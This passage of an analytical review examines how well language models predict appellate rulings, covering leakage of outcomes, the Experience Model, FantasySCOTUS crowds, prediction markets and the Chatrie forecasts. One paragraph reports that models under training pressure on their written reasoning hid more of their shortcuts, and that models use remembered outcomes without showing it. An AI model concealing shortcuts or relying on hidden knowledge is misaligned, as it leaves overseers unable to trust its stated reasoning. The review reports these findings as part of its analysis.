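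### How much of the score could be memory

The scores look high partly because of the scale. If petitioners won 66% of these cases, a constant forecast of 66% would score about 0.78. The 66% rate is an assumption based on the Supreme Court's history, since the paper does not report how many petitioners won. On this assumption, TimeSPEC beats the constant forecast by 0.042 and unchecked search beats it by 0.059. The difference of 0.017 between them is more than a quarter of unchecked search's gain over the constant forecast, though it looks negligible beside a score of 0.835. With 100 cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

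The comparison with shares has a similar problem. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average in that test, so leaked knowledge could raise the score much further than it could for court cases.

Remembering a few results could explain the whole improvement over the constant forecast. Suppose a model recalled the results of 18 out of 100 cases with certainty and answered 66% for the other 82. If petitioners won equally often in both groups, it would score about 0.816, almost exactly the 0.815 that Qwen3.5-35B scored with only the date instruction. This does not show that Qwen3.5-35B remembered 18 results. Its score is also evidence against more extensive use of memory, because a model that remembered and used most of the results would have scored much higher.

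Adding the checker lowered the score by only 0.002, which the paper presents as evidence that memory contributed almost nothing. But the checker may only make the model less confident in an answer it remembers. In *Hargress*, the forecast moved from 0% to 15%, which lowered the score for that case by 0.0225. If the same thing happened in all 17 cases in which the most influential claim was leaked, the average score would fall by about 0.004, so the small drop fits either explanation.

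Comparing the four methods also cannot detect leakage in the case descriptions. The descriptions came from the Supreme Court Database and Oyez, whose coders and editors may have written them after the ruling. All four methods used the same descriptions, so any leakage would tend to raise every score and leave the differences between methods small.

The most basic limitation is that the leakage rate covers only what the model writes down. A model can remember a result, list only old precedents, and get a leakage rate of zero. The weighting does not help, because the program includes the names of the case and the parties in every request for a new forecast. If those names are enough for the model to recall the result, its forecast will be about the same with or without the claims, and the memory behind it will get no weight. TimeSPEC's final step has the same weakness, since the model that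 reads the approved claims still has its memory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence that models can use recalled knowledge without showing it in their reasoning. They had GPT-4o search the models' step-by-step reasoning for references to later events. When the models were told to ignore such events, about 98–99% of the reasoning contained no references to them, but the models still did better on questions whose outcomes they could have learned in training. Models trained specifically to reason had slightly fewer of these references than the others but a larger remaining gap in Brier score (0.097 against 0.067). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related problem. During a small training run that put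 direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A better test of the paper's conclusion would use court cases decided after the model's knowledge cutoff, just as the paper's 827 general questions were resolved after it. If the model also scored about 0.815 on those cases, using descriptions written before the rulings, memory of the rulings could not explain the score.

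## How well language models predict appellate decisions

Few published tests use rulings issued after the model's training cutoff and documents written before those rulings. The best evidence covers two terms of the US Supreme Court. A specially trained model correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes in October Term 2024, and researchers tested four commercial models on October Term 2025.

### Nine simulated justices

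In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) built a separate language model for each of the nine Supreme Court justices who sat together from 2010 to 2016. Hamilton first trained GPT-2, a small early model, on the Court's unanimous decisions, then trained a copy of it on each justice's opinions. Each copy was given the subject of a case and a short description of the dispute, and wrote an opinion and a decision. The forecast was the majority of the nine decisions.

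The system got 60% of 96 test cases right. Hamilton reports a kappa score of 0.18 (0 means chance agreement, 1 perfect agreement), which suggests that chance alone would have given about 51%. Accuracy ranged from 50% for Justice Scalia to 65% for Justice Alito. A single model trained on all the majority opinions scored 54%.

Even this modest result may partly reflect leakage, because Hamilton had GPT-3 describe each dispute by summarizing the syllabus, the official digest at the top of a published opinion, which includes the ruling. The simulated justices also cited precedents that do not exist. Hamilton suggests that if such arguments can predict votes, the Court's own decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons, but a simpler explanation is that the descriptions contained clues to the rulings.

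### How the Experience Model makes a forecast

Stiglitz calls the model behind the 82% result the Experience Model. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Stiglitz fine-tuned it (trained it further for this task) on about 8,500 votes from OT2010 to OT2023. He used a method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Training took three to four hours on one graphics processor.

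For each case, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, but left out news and expert commentary. The collected documents contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so other language models first extracted a structured list of features. The list covers the legal question and the likely consequences of each possible rule. It also includes how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions favored that side, and who interrupted whom.

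The Experience Model then estimates the probability that a given justice will vote to reverse in a given case. It repeats each forecast several times with random parts of the network switched off, then averages the results to get the final probability.

To forecast the case outcome, a program simulates the nine votes 10,000 times and counts how often a majority reverses. The simulation has to allow for justices voting together, and Stiglitz uses a one-factor Gaussian copula for this. In its standard form, the program draws one random number *Z* that all the justices share and a separate random number *ε*ᵢ for each justice, all from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Justice *i* votes to reverse if

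√ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ) × *ε*ᵢ < Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢ)

*p*ᵢ is the model's probability for that justice, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a threshold that the left side falls below with that probability. The value of ρ ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value makes the justices more likely to vote the same way. In the earlier example of nine justices who each have a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority falls from 73% with ρ at 0 to about 63% with ρ at 0.5 and 60% with ρ at 1. Treating the votes as independent would therefore make the case forecasts too confident.

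### Five more cases than the simplest rule

The Experience Model predicted 82% of the 56 cases correctly, five more cases than always predicting "reverse" (73%). Its skill scores against a constant forecast are about 25% for votes and 18% for cases. These were calculated from rounded Brier scores, so the exact values could be from 23% to 27% for votes and from 16% to 21% for cases.

Stiglitz's accuracy figures for each area of law make it possible to work out where the five extra cases came from:

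| Subject | Cases | Right with "always reverse" | Right with the Experience Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Judicial power | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| First Amendment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Civil rights, due process and others | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| **Total** | **56** | **41** | **46** |

In the economic cases, the model predicted "reverse" all 16 times, so its accuracy there equals the share of those cases that were reversed. Two of its four "affirm" predictions in criminal procedure were right, as were all five of its "affirm" predictions in other areas.

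Stiglitz suggests that criminal procedure is hard to predict because judges have more discretion there, but he also considers other explanations, such as defendants pursuing weaker claims. The base rate also explains part of the difficulty, because the Court reversed in only six of these ten cases, and any forecaster who leans toward "reverse" would do worse on them. Stiglitz notes that leaving them out raises the model's accuracy to 87%, but it also raises the accuracy of always predicting "reverse" to 76%.

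The model can beat "always reverse" only if more than half of its "affirm" predictions are right. It got seven out of nine, but a forecaster who is right half the time on average would do at least that well about 9% of the time. These predictions suggest real knowledge of the cases, but they are weaker evidence that the model would beat "always reverse" in future terms.

The 82% accuracy is also higher than the model's own probabilities imply. According to Stiglitz, the forecasts for the 56 cases fit a bell curve with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points. If those probabilities were exactly right, choosing the likelier outcome each time would be correct in about 38 cases on average, but the model was correct in 46. If the cases were independent, luck would produce a surplus that large only about once in a hundred terms, so the model was probably too cautious. Its forecasts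 with at least 75% confidence, about 14 according to the same bell curve, were all correct. But cases in the same term are not fully independent, and part of the surplus may be luck.

Accuracy also depended on when the Court ruled. The model was right in two-thirds of the cases decided from March to May and in 90% of those decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings. Stiglitz thinks this is because these cases, though politically divisive, often split the justices along familiar lines. This is plausible, but a higher reversal rate in June could also explain some of the improvement, and the article does not give that rate. A forecaster also cannot tell at argument which cases the Court will decide in June.

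The model can also err by relying on familiar patterns. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires websites with sexual content to check visitors' ages. The model predicted that Justices Thomas and Alito would vote to reverse the lower court's ruling in favor of the law, perhaps because they often side with free speech claims against regulation. Instead, Thomas wrote the Court's opinion upholding the law, and Alito joined it.

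### Could the model's inputs reveal the outcome?

Llama 3.1 cannot have learned the OT2024 rulings in its original training, because Meta published it in July 2024, before the term began. The models that extracted the features may have learned them. Stiglitz describes these models only as "frontier LLMs", and his article dates from April 2026, about ten months after the term ended. Some models of that period had training data that covered every ruling. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.4, for example. A model with a cutoff in 2024 could have seen few of the rulings, if any.

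If an extraction model's training data included the rulings, it might have described the consequences of the losing side's position less favorably. The version of the Experience Model without oral argument is some evidence against a large leak of this kind. It used features from the same briefs and lower-court decisions. If those features had revealed the rulings, its accuracy should have been much higher than 71%, which is slightly below the accuracy of always predicting reversal.

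That evidence does not cover the features from oral argument. Labeling a question as hostile takes some judgment, and an extraction model that had learned which side lost might label more of the questions to that side as hostile. Stiglitz could check this by extracting the features again with an open model published before October 2024.

Leakage could also have lowered the score. The extraction models' own training data probably included the outcomes of most of the older cases used to train the Experience Model. If the extracted descriptions of those cases contained hints that the OT2024 descriptions lacked, the Experience Model would have learned to rely on hints that were missing from the test.

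A smaller concern is that Stiglitz may have used the test term, OT2024, to guide the design of the model. He says that fixing a fault in the training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, but not whether he measured this on OT2024. If he did, the 82% may be slightly too high.

### What oral argument adds

Lawyers have long tried to predict rulings from the justices' questions. Shortly before he became Chief Justice, John Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time, according to Stiglitz. Dickinson's *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) used the wording of the questions instead. Its program learned, separately for each justice, how questions to a party differ when the justice later votes for or against that party. It correctly predicted 73% of votes in the 1998 to 2015 terms. Always guessing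 a vote to reverse would have been right about 57% of the time over the 35 terms to 2015.

These results show how well the questions alone predict votes, but a forecaster who has already read the briefs may learn less from them. Oral argument still improved the Experience Model's predictions. When the model was trained without it, accuracy on votes fell from 74% to 70%, and the share of "affirm" votes it identified fell from 61% to 30%.

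The benefit was concentrated in a few justices:

| Justice | Accuracy with argument | Effect of adding argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | Gain of 10 points or more |
| Jackson | 86% | Gain of 10 points or more |
| Gorsuch | 70% | Gain of about 15 points |
| Roberts | 77% | Modest gain |
| Kagan | 71% | Modest gain |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | Little change or slight loss |
| Barrett | 70% | Little change or slight loss |
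| Thomas | 70% | Little change or slight loss |
| Alito | 67% | Little change or slight loss |

Stiglitz offers two explanations. Sotomayor and Jackson may reveal more of their views when they ask questions, since the model predicted their votes about as well as other justices' without the oral argument. For Gorsuch, the model was right only about 55% of the time without it, so the facts of a case may be a poor guide to his approach, and the questions may provide some of the missing information.

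Chance may explain part of the pattern. Each justice cast only about 55 votes, so a gain of ten percentage points is five or six votes. The two versions also differed slightly in training, because Stiglitz gave the one without argument one fewer pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

The effect also varied by subject. Oral argument improved vote predictions in cases on criminal procedure, free speech, due process and unions, but made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy in cases on economic activity, civil rights, attorneys and federal taxation.

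### General-purpose models on a whole term

A simpler approach is to give a general-purpose model the material for a case and ask for a prediction. *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (Haim et al., 2026) tested several models this way on OT2023 cases. According to Stiglitz, the models predicted between 76% and 82% of outcomes correctly. Always predicting "reverse" would have been right 71% of the time since 2007.

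The best-scoring of these models matched the Experience Model without any special training, but it may have done so because its training data included the rulings. The Court finished October Term 2023 in the summer of 2024, well before the study appeared. The scores are evidence of forecasting only for models whose training data ended before the rulings.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) used a more recent term, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in OT2025. All four models were released before the term's first arguments in October 2025, so their original training data cannot include the rulings. Later model updates, or web searches made after a ruling, could still have revealed the outcomes to the models.

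In an abstract that gives no figures, Stillwell and Harrington report that some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate but conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds.

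Vote-level accuracy can hide this error. Suppose a model predicts that the six conservative justices will outvote the three liberals, but the Court rules 9–0 for the side the conservatives were expected to favor. The model gets the winner and six of the nine votes right, even though it wrongly predicted an ideological split. If the Court rules 9–0 for the other side, the model gets the winner wrong but still gets three votes right. Such errors matter because nearly 44% of the argued appeals that term ended unanimously.

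This is the most useful test of general-purpose models so far because it covers a complete term that began after their release. Its conclusion fits the Experience Model's results, which were strong in cases that split along party lines. But the four models date from 2025, and newer models, which are considerably more capable, may make fewer of these errors.

Legal software companies now sell products built on such models. In June 2026, the National Law Review published forecasts of *Chatrie*, the phone location case, that CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé had made after oral argument but before the ruling. All three predicted that the Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court ruled in the direction they predicted, but by 6–3. One case is very little evidence of how accurate the products are.

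### Giving models a justice's legal philosophy

If models rely too much on ideology, a better description of how each justice interprets the law might help. Zheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They had a language model read each justice's earlier opinions and rate the justice on 14 pairs of opposing views. One pair was natural law, which ties law to morality, and legal positivism, which treats law as whatever recognized institutions have established. They averaged the ratings to form a profile of each justice.

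Ten models then received the facts of a case, a yes-or-no legal question and a profile of an unnamed justice, and had to predict that justice's answer. The test covered the two justices who wrote the majority opinion and the dissent in each of the 110 divided cases described earlier. These two always gave opposite answers, so a model without a profile would be right exactly half the time.

| Justice to predict | Accuracy without a profile | Accuracy with a profile |
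|---|---|---|
| Author of the majority opinion | 91% | 83% |
| Author of the dissent | 9% | 41% |
| Both | 50% | 62% |

The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 71%, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored 52%, barely above chance. The profiles helped the models identify dissenters, but the models still predicted the majority's position for most dissenters.

Zheng and colleagues argue that because the justices' names are withheld, a correct answer must come from reasoning about legal philosophy. But a model could also answer from memory, because the profiles probably indicate whether a justice is liberal or conservative. If its training data included that the liberal justices dissented in a case, it would only have to recognize a profile as liberal to get the answer right.

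The gain of 12 points also depends on the test's equal mix of majority authors and dissenters. In the divided cases of OT2024, only about 30% of votes were dissents. If the profiles helped on dissenters and hurt on the majority by the same amounts there, the net gain would be only about four points. A test on pending cases could show whether that smaller gain is real.

### Other appellate courts

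Evidence from outside the US Supreme Court is much more limited. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested GPT-5.4 on 22 freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The model got 18 cases right with a simple prompt and 17 with either of two prompts that guided its legal reasoning. Predicting a violation in every case would also have got 17 right.

The test was flawed because the model received about 5,000 words of facts and national law from each finished judgment, along with a list of the precedents the court cited in its reasoning. The judgments date from April 2025 onward and the model's training data runs to the end of August, so some of them may also have been in that data. Even with these advantages, the model beat the simplest rule by at most one case.

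The study also found that reasoning rated as more thorough did not lead to better predictions. Three law students rated the thoroughness of each step in the model's reasoning on a five-point scale. The average was 3.95 with the simple prompt and 4.45 with an expert's step-by-step instructions, but the model predicted one fewer case correctly with the expert's instructions.

Trautmann and colleagues ran an earlier test in 2022 on cases from the same court and the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland. According to *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), language models that weren't trained for the task beat the simple baselines but did worse than models that were.

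In *Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?*, Jenkins (2025), a lawyer, gave two versions of ChatGPT only the oral argument transcripts from that court's last 25 cases and asked them to predict the outcome and the vote. Transcripts are a better kind of input because they record what people said before the ruling, so they contain no hindsight. The models could still get the results of decided cases from memory or web search. The scores are available only to the newspaper's subscribers.

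The Experience Model's approach does not work for some courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, do not publish dissents, so a model cannot learn how their individual judges vote and would have to predict the outcome directly.

There appears to be no clean test of a language model on pending cases in the US federal courts of appeals. Stiglitz calls these courts a natural next step because they decide many more cases than the Supreme Court. However, their reversal rate is very different from the Supreme Court's. At a rate like the First Circuit's 14%, never predicting a reversal would be right 86% of the time, so a model with 82% accuracy would do worse.

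A backtest should include the judges' names only if the court had announced them by the forecast date. Federal appeals courts usually assign three judges to a case. Stiglitz reports that the D.C. Circuit announces the names about two months before argument and the Eighth Circuit about one month before, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument. Supplying the names in a forecast dated a week before argument would therefore leak information for the last three courts but not for the first two.

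## Human crowds, markets and forecasts recorded before the ruling

A forecast published before the court rules cannot draw on the outcome, whatever text the forecaster has seen. People have forecast Supreme Court cases this way for years, in prediction leagues and on betting markets. A few researchers and lawyers now also publish language models' forecasts before the ruling.

### How FantasySCOTUS pools predictions

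FantasySCOTUS is a free online league that the law professor Josh Blackman started in 2009. It lists a case within days of the Supreme Court agreeing to hear it. Players predict whether each justice will vote to affirm or reverse, and earn ten points for every vote they predict correctly. According to FantasySCOTUS, they can enter a prediction at any time until the Court releases its decision. They can also watch the other players' combined predictions as they come in.

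Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, studied more than 7,000 players and 425 cases from October Terms 2011 to 2016. They used each player's last prediction for each vote and combined the predictions in a weighted average:

crowd's score for a justice = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if player *i* predicts a vote to reverse and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that player gets. A score above one half means that the crowd predicts a vote to reverse. The results depend heavily on whose predictions count:

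| Players who count | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Only the most accurate player so far | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| The same, but with at least five earlier cases | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| The top 22 with at least five earlier cases, weighted by rank | 80.8% | 77.1% |
| None (always "reverse") | 64.6% | 61.5% |

A simple majority of all players beat "always reverse" by only about eight cases over six terms. The majority's F1 score for reversals was 69.2, against 78.4 for "always reverse". Together with the accuracy figure, this implies that the majority predicted "affirm" in more than half of the cases and correctly predicted fewer than 60% of the reversals. Many players probably didn't know how often the Court reverses. Turnover was high: the average player took part in 1.09 terms, and only six people played in all six terms.

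The last crowd in the table performs much better because it leaves out casual players and gives higher-ranked players more weight. Each player's weight is exp(−0.1 × rank), so the top player counts about eight times as much as the 22nd. If only the players ranked 1, 10 and 22 predict a vote, their weights are 0.90, 0.37 and 0.11. If the first predicts "affirm" and the other two predict "reverse", the score, which is the share of the total weight behind "reverse", is 0.35, so the crowd's forecast is "affirm".

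The 80.8% accuracy often quoted for human crowds is the best result from 277,201 ways of combining the same predictions. Each method ranked players only on earlier cases, so no forecast used future information, but nobody in 2011 could have known which method would be most accurate. The average across all the methods was about 74%, which is a better estimate of what someone choosing a method in advance would have achieved. That is more than nine points above "always reverse", a rule that all but eight of the methods beat.

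The cutoff in Katz and colleagues' study is slightly unclear. They counted predictions cast before midnight on the day of the decision, and the Court releases its opinions at around 10 a.m. If midnight meant the end of that day, some of the counted predictions could have been made after the ruling, unless the site had already closed the case.

### The crowd's record since then

The league has published its crowd's accuracy for later terms. In OT2024, the crowd correctly predicted 42 of 55 cases (76.36%), according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The figure for the previous term was 83.05%. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022* gives 75% for OT2022 and 81% for the term before. Stiglitz puts the crowd's accuracy on individual votes in OT2024 at about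 80%.

Predicting "reverse" every time would have been right in 73% of OT2024 cases, so the crowd beat that rule by only one or two cases. The crowd's record is stronger over the three terms ending with OT2024, when it averaged about 78% accuracy, compared with a long-run reversal rate of 71%.

These scores are much higher than the 66% for a simple majority in the earlier study, but the announcements do not include the method the league now uses to combine predictions. Participation also fell from 1,951 players in the 2013 term to 621 in 2016, while the average player predicted more cases. In *Justice Alito*, an April 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman writes that interest has faded further but a dedicated group remains. He also thinks the Court has become more predictable, with fewer votes in doubt in most cases.

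The OT2024 winner, politics student Kirill Muzyka, described relying mainly on oral argument. Muzyka listens for friendly questions, on the theory that justices press both sides but seldom help the side they will vote against. Muzyka finds Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson the easiest to read. Oral argument also greatly improved the predictions of Stiglitz's model for Sotomayor and Jackson, but helped little or not at all for Alito. Muzyka had more trouble with technical statutory cases than with prominent constitutional ones, in which the justices often seem to have decided beforehand.

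### Why the crowd and the model are hard to compare

The Experience Model correctly predicted 46 of 56 cases, and the crowd correctly predicted 42 of 55 in the same term. Stiglitz presents this as the model surpassing human crowds at the case level. The gap is only three or four cases, which could easily be chance, and the two forecasts were based on different information.

Players can keep reading news and commentary for months after oral argument, when the model's forecast is already final. They can also notice that a ruling is taking a long time, or learn from other decisions the Court issues in the meantime. Given these advantages, the model did well to match them.

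However, the players' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because few of them use all of that time. In the study by Katz and colleagues, players made only about 1.1 predictions per vote on average, so most never changed their minds. The crowd's final forecast combines predictions made before the argument with others made on the morning of the ruling. A fairer comparison would use only the predictions the crowd had made by the day of argument.

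Pooling predictions is another advantage. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent errors, their majority is right 68% of the time. In the 2002 contest, the specialists were right 59% of the time individually and about 66% when their predictions were pooled. FantasySCOTUS players see the same commentary and one another's combined predictions, so they probably share many errors and gain less from pooling than they would if their errors were independent.

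Comparing a crowd with a single expert can also overstate the crowd's advantage. *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011), on Josh Blackman's blog, reports that the crowd got 11 of 14 late-term cases right (79%), against nine (64%) for Tom Goldstein of SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court. But Goldstein made no prediction in two of the cases, so he was right in 75% of the 12 he did predict.

For these reasons, a crowd's score is a benchmark for how predictable a court term was, and a model that scores lower does not necessarily understand the cases less well. The comparison would be cleaner if people and models answered the same questions by the same deadline.

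### The SCOTUSbot challenge

*The Economist* and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, set up a contest to predict Supreme Court decisions in the 2025–26 term. *The Economist* had already asked language models about prominent cases from the previous term, under the name SCOTUSbot. This time, it planned to have models forecast several more cases while members of the public forecast the same cases on the site, according to Good Judgment Open's *The Economist: 2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*. The challenge ran until 1 July 2026, the day after the Court issued its last opinions of the term (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in review*).

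The contest's basic design is good because nobody could know the answers when it opened, and people and models predicted the same cases. The announcement does not include the models' names, their instructions or either side's scores, so it cannot show who forecast better.

A contest made up of prominent cases could favor either people or models, and its result would be weak evidence about the rest of the Court's work. Prominent cases attract the most commentary, which helps people and any model with a search tool. Muzyka found them easier to predict than technical cases, but Stillwell and Harrington found that language models predicted too many ideological splits in them.

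### The betting on the tariff case

The price of a contract on a prediction market combines many people's opinions into a single probability. If the contract pays $1 if an event happens, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance will buy it at 40 cents, and such purchases push the price up until buyers and sellers balance. The price is useful as an advance forecast because the market records it continuously and nobody can revise it later.

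The tariff case drew more than $10 million in bets. Polymarket and Kalshi both opened contracts on 2 September 2025, a week before the Court agreed to hear the case. The table tracks the government's chance of winning, as implied by market prices, and lists the squared error of each price given that the government lost.

| Date | Event | Government's chance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Both sides file their briefs | About 40–50% on Polymarket | 0.16–0.25 |
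| 5 November, morning | Just before oral argument | About 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 November, during argument | The government's lawyer speaks | 18% at the lowest | 0.03 |
| After the argument | Prices settle | About 25% | 0.06 |
| Early 2026 | No ruling yet | Mid-30s at the highest | About 0.12 |
| 20 February 2026, morning | The day of the ruling | 24% on Polymarket | 0.06 |

The briefs hardly moved the price, even though they contained each side's full argument. Traders may have expected their contents, since two lower courts had already heard the same arguments. The fall on 5 November began before the challengers' lawyer had spoken, so traders were reacting either to the justices' questions to the government's lawyer or to that lawyer's answers, but the price alone cannot show which.

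The rise early in 2026 moved the market away from the eventual outcome. Traders perhaps took the wait as a sign that the justices were more divided than they had seemed, or that the government's position had improved. A model forecast dated late January should therefore have a different market benchmark from one dated 6 November, even though almost nothing about the case had changed between those dates.

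One contract cannot show whether such markets are calibrated. A price of 25% is consistent with the government's loss, but a win would have been consistent with it too. Testing calibration would take dozens of contracts, and traders tend to be interested in only a few famous cases. Obscure cases would have fewer bets, so one large trader could move the price more easily.

### Three legal AI products forecast *Chatrie*

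The clearest published forecast by commercial AI products concerns *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019, a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous location records for phones within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. The police then chose which of these phones to request more records on, and finally which owners' names to request, without going back to a judge for either choice.

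One of the names was Okello Chatrie, who argued that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Chatrie lost in the Fourth Circuit, where 14 of 15 judges voted to allow the evidence but disagreed about why. Seven thought obtaining the records was not a search, and seven thought it was.

The Supreme Court heard the case on 27 April 2026. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) then gave CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé the same five documents: the petition, each side's main brief, the first volume of the case record and the transcript of the argument. It used a single prompt to instruct each product to act as the Court and use only these documents. Each product had to predict and explain all nine votes, draft a majority opinion and a separate one, and rate its confidence as high, medium or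 low.

The article appeared on 17 June, twelve days before the ruling. The team published early because legal databases and search results would soon contain the opinion, and readers could not then tell whether a product had predicted the outcome or looked it up. The team labelled each product's answers with a number instead of its name. The table compares the products' forecasts with the votes as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes them.

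| Justice | Platforms 1 and 2 | Platform 3 | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | For Chatrie | For Chatrie | For Chatrie |
| Gorsuch | For Chatrie | For Chatrie | For Chatrie |
| Kavanaugh | Against | For Chatrie | For Chatrie |
| Barrett | Against | For Chatrie | Against |
| Thomas, Alito | Against | Against | Against |

All three products picked the winner and got eight of nine votes right. Always predicting a reversal would also have picked the winner, but with six votes right. Predicting that the liberal justices would side with the defendant and the conservatives with the government would have gotten six votes right but picked the wrong winner. The forecasts for Roberts and Gorsuch are therefore the best evidence that the products used more than ideology.

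Their reasons were partly right. All three expected Gorsuch to stress property rights, and he did write separately that location records belong to the user. They also expected several justices to object that police had controlled the second and third steps. Jackson and Sotomayor made that objection in a separate opinion, but the majority did not rule on it. The majority decided only that obtaining the records was a search, and left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant had been valid. Platform 3 predicted Kavanaugh's vote correctly but expected it to rest on the second and third steps, whereas he joined the majority opinion.

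### Were the reporters wrong?

Most reporters who heard the argument thought the government was ahead. AP's *Supreme Court seems inclined to allow police to use geofence warrants* (2026) gives that reading in its title, and States Newsroom's *US Supreme Court weighs how far police investigations can go* (2026) called it likely that police could keep seeking such warrants. In ABC News's *Supreme Court grapples with limits to 'geofence warrants' over privacy concerns*, Dwyer (2026) described many justices as sympathetic to the government's arguments. Totenberg (2026) was more cautious, writing in NPR's *Privacy and law enforcement clash* that the Court seemed divided.

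Feldman's warning against trusting such readings of the argument is fair when it comes to predicting the winner. But the reporters were mostly writing about whether police could keep using these warrants, and the ruling did not forbid them. It required a reasonable search, which generally means getting a warrant, and the police in this case had one. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers relied on it in good faith. The contrast between accurate software and mistaken reporters is therefore weaker than the 6–3 result suggests.

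Even the official result depends on the wording. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) describes the decision as reversing the Fourth Circuit, but the judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) uses the word "vacated". Prediction studies usually count this as a reversal, so the products get credit for it. A contract that required the word "reversed" would not have paid out.

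### What one correct case can show

The early publication date rules out leakage of the outcome, which is more than most of the backtests with hundreds of cases can offer.

One correct forecast is very weak evidence of accuracy, as the National Law Review team stressed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a product can predict 82% of outcomes or that it always predicts reversal and is right 71% of the time. One correct prediction of a reversal raises the probability of the first possibility from 50% to 82 / (82 + 71), or 54%. The three products' agreement adds little, because they had the same documents and prompt and may run on related language models.

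The team also could not be sure that the products had relied only on the documents. If a product used outside commentary, its forecast would still be honest, because that commentary was public at the time. But the forecast would not measure how well the product can analyze a case on its own.

### Longer records

Jenkins tested ChatGPT on 25 California Supreme Court cases, a more useful number. Jenkins ran the experiment in early summer, but the article came out in September 2025, so the publication date alone cannot establish that the forecasts came before the rulings.

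Stiglitz publishes live forecasts from the Experience Model on a research log. Because the model has to forecast pending cases, it uses the case documents instead of the Supreme Court Database, which takes a team months to code for each term. It also leaves out commentary, partly because obscure cases attract hardly any.

The 82% accuracy comes from the backtest on OT2024, not from these live forecasts. Stiglitz's article appeared about two months before OT2025 ended, so it could not report a full term of live results. Scoring every live forecast from that term would be the most direct check on the 82%.

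### What a forecaster should register

A date alone leaves a lot of room for error or selective reporting. The *Chatrie* test met some of the other requirements and missed others:

| What to fix in advance | What can go wrong otherwise | The *Chatrie* test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider changes the model, and nobody can repeat the forecast | Names the products but not their versions, and hides which gave which answer |
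| Prompt and number of runs | The forecaster tries several and reports the best | Full prompt published; one run per product |
| Inputs | The model reads news, other forecasts or market prices | Five items listed; outside sources possible |
| Probability | Nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration | High, medium or low confidence requested; no probability |
| Date | The forecast may follow the ruling | Published twelve days before |
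| Scoring rule | The forecaster decides afterward what counts as correct | "Reverse" not defined |
| List of cases | Failures go unreported | One case |

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so the registration should include the prompt, the number of runs and the method for combining their answers into one probability.

The full list of cases is the easiest item to overlook, because each forecast can be honest on its own. Suppose 20 companies each forecast five different cases by always predicting "reverse", and each forecast has a 70% chance of being right. Each company then has a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of getting all five right, so about three will have a perfect record. If only those three advertise their results, the public will see 15 correct forecasts and no errors.

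The simplest protection against picking favorable cases is to commit, before a term's first argument, to forecasting every case argued that term. Stillwell and Harrington covered every argued case in OT2025, although it is unclear from their abstract whether they recorded the forecasts before the rulings. The commitment also has to include a rule for cases that end without a normal decision. FantasySCOTUS does not score cases that the Court dismisses, and Katz and colleagues left out cases that the parties settled. Both exclusions are reasonable, but a forecaster who chooses them afterward can use them to drop an embarrassing prediction.

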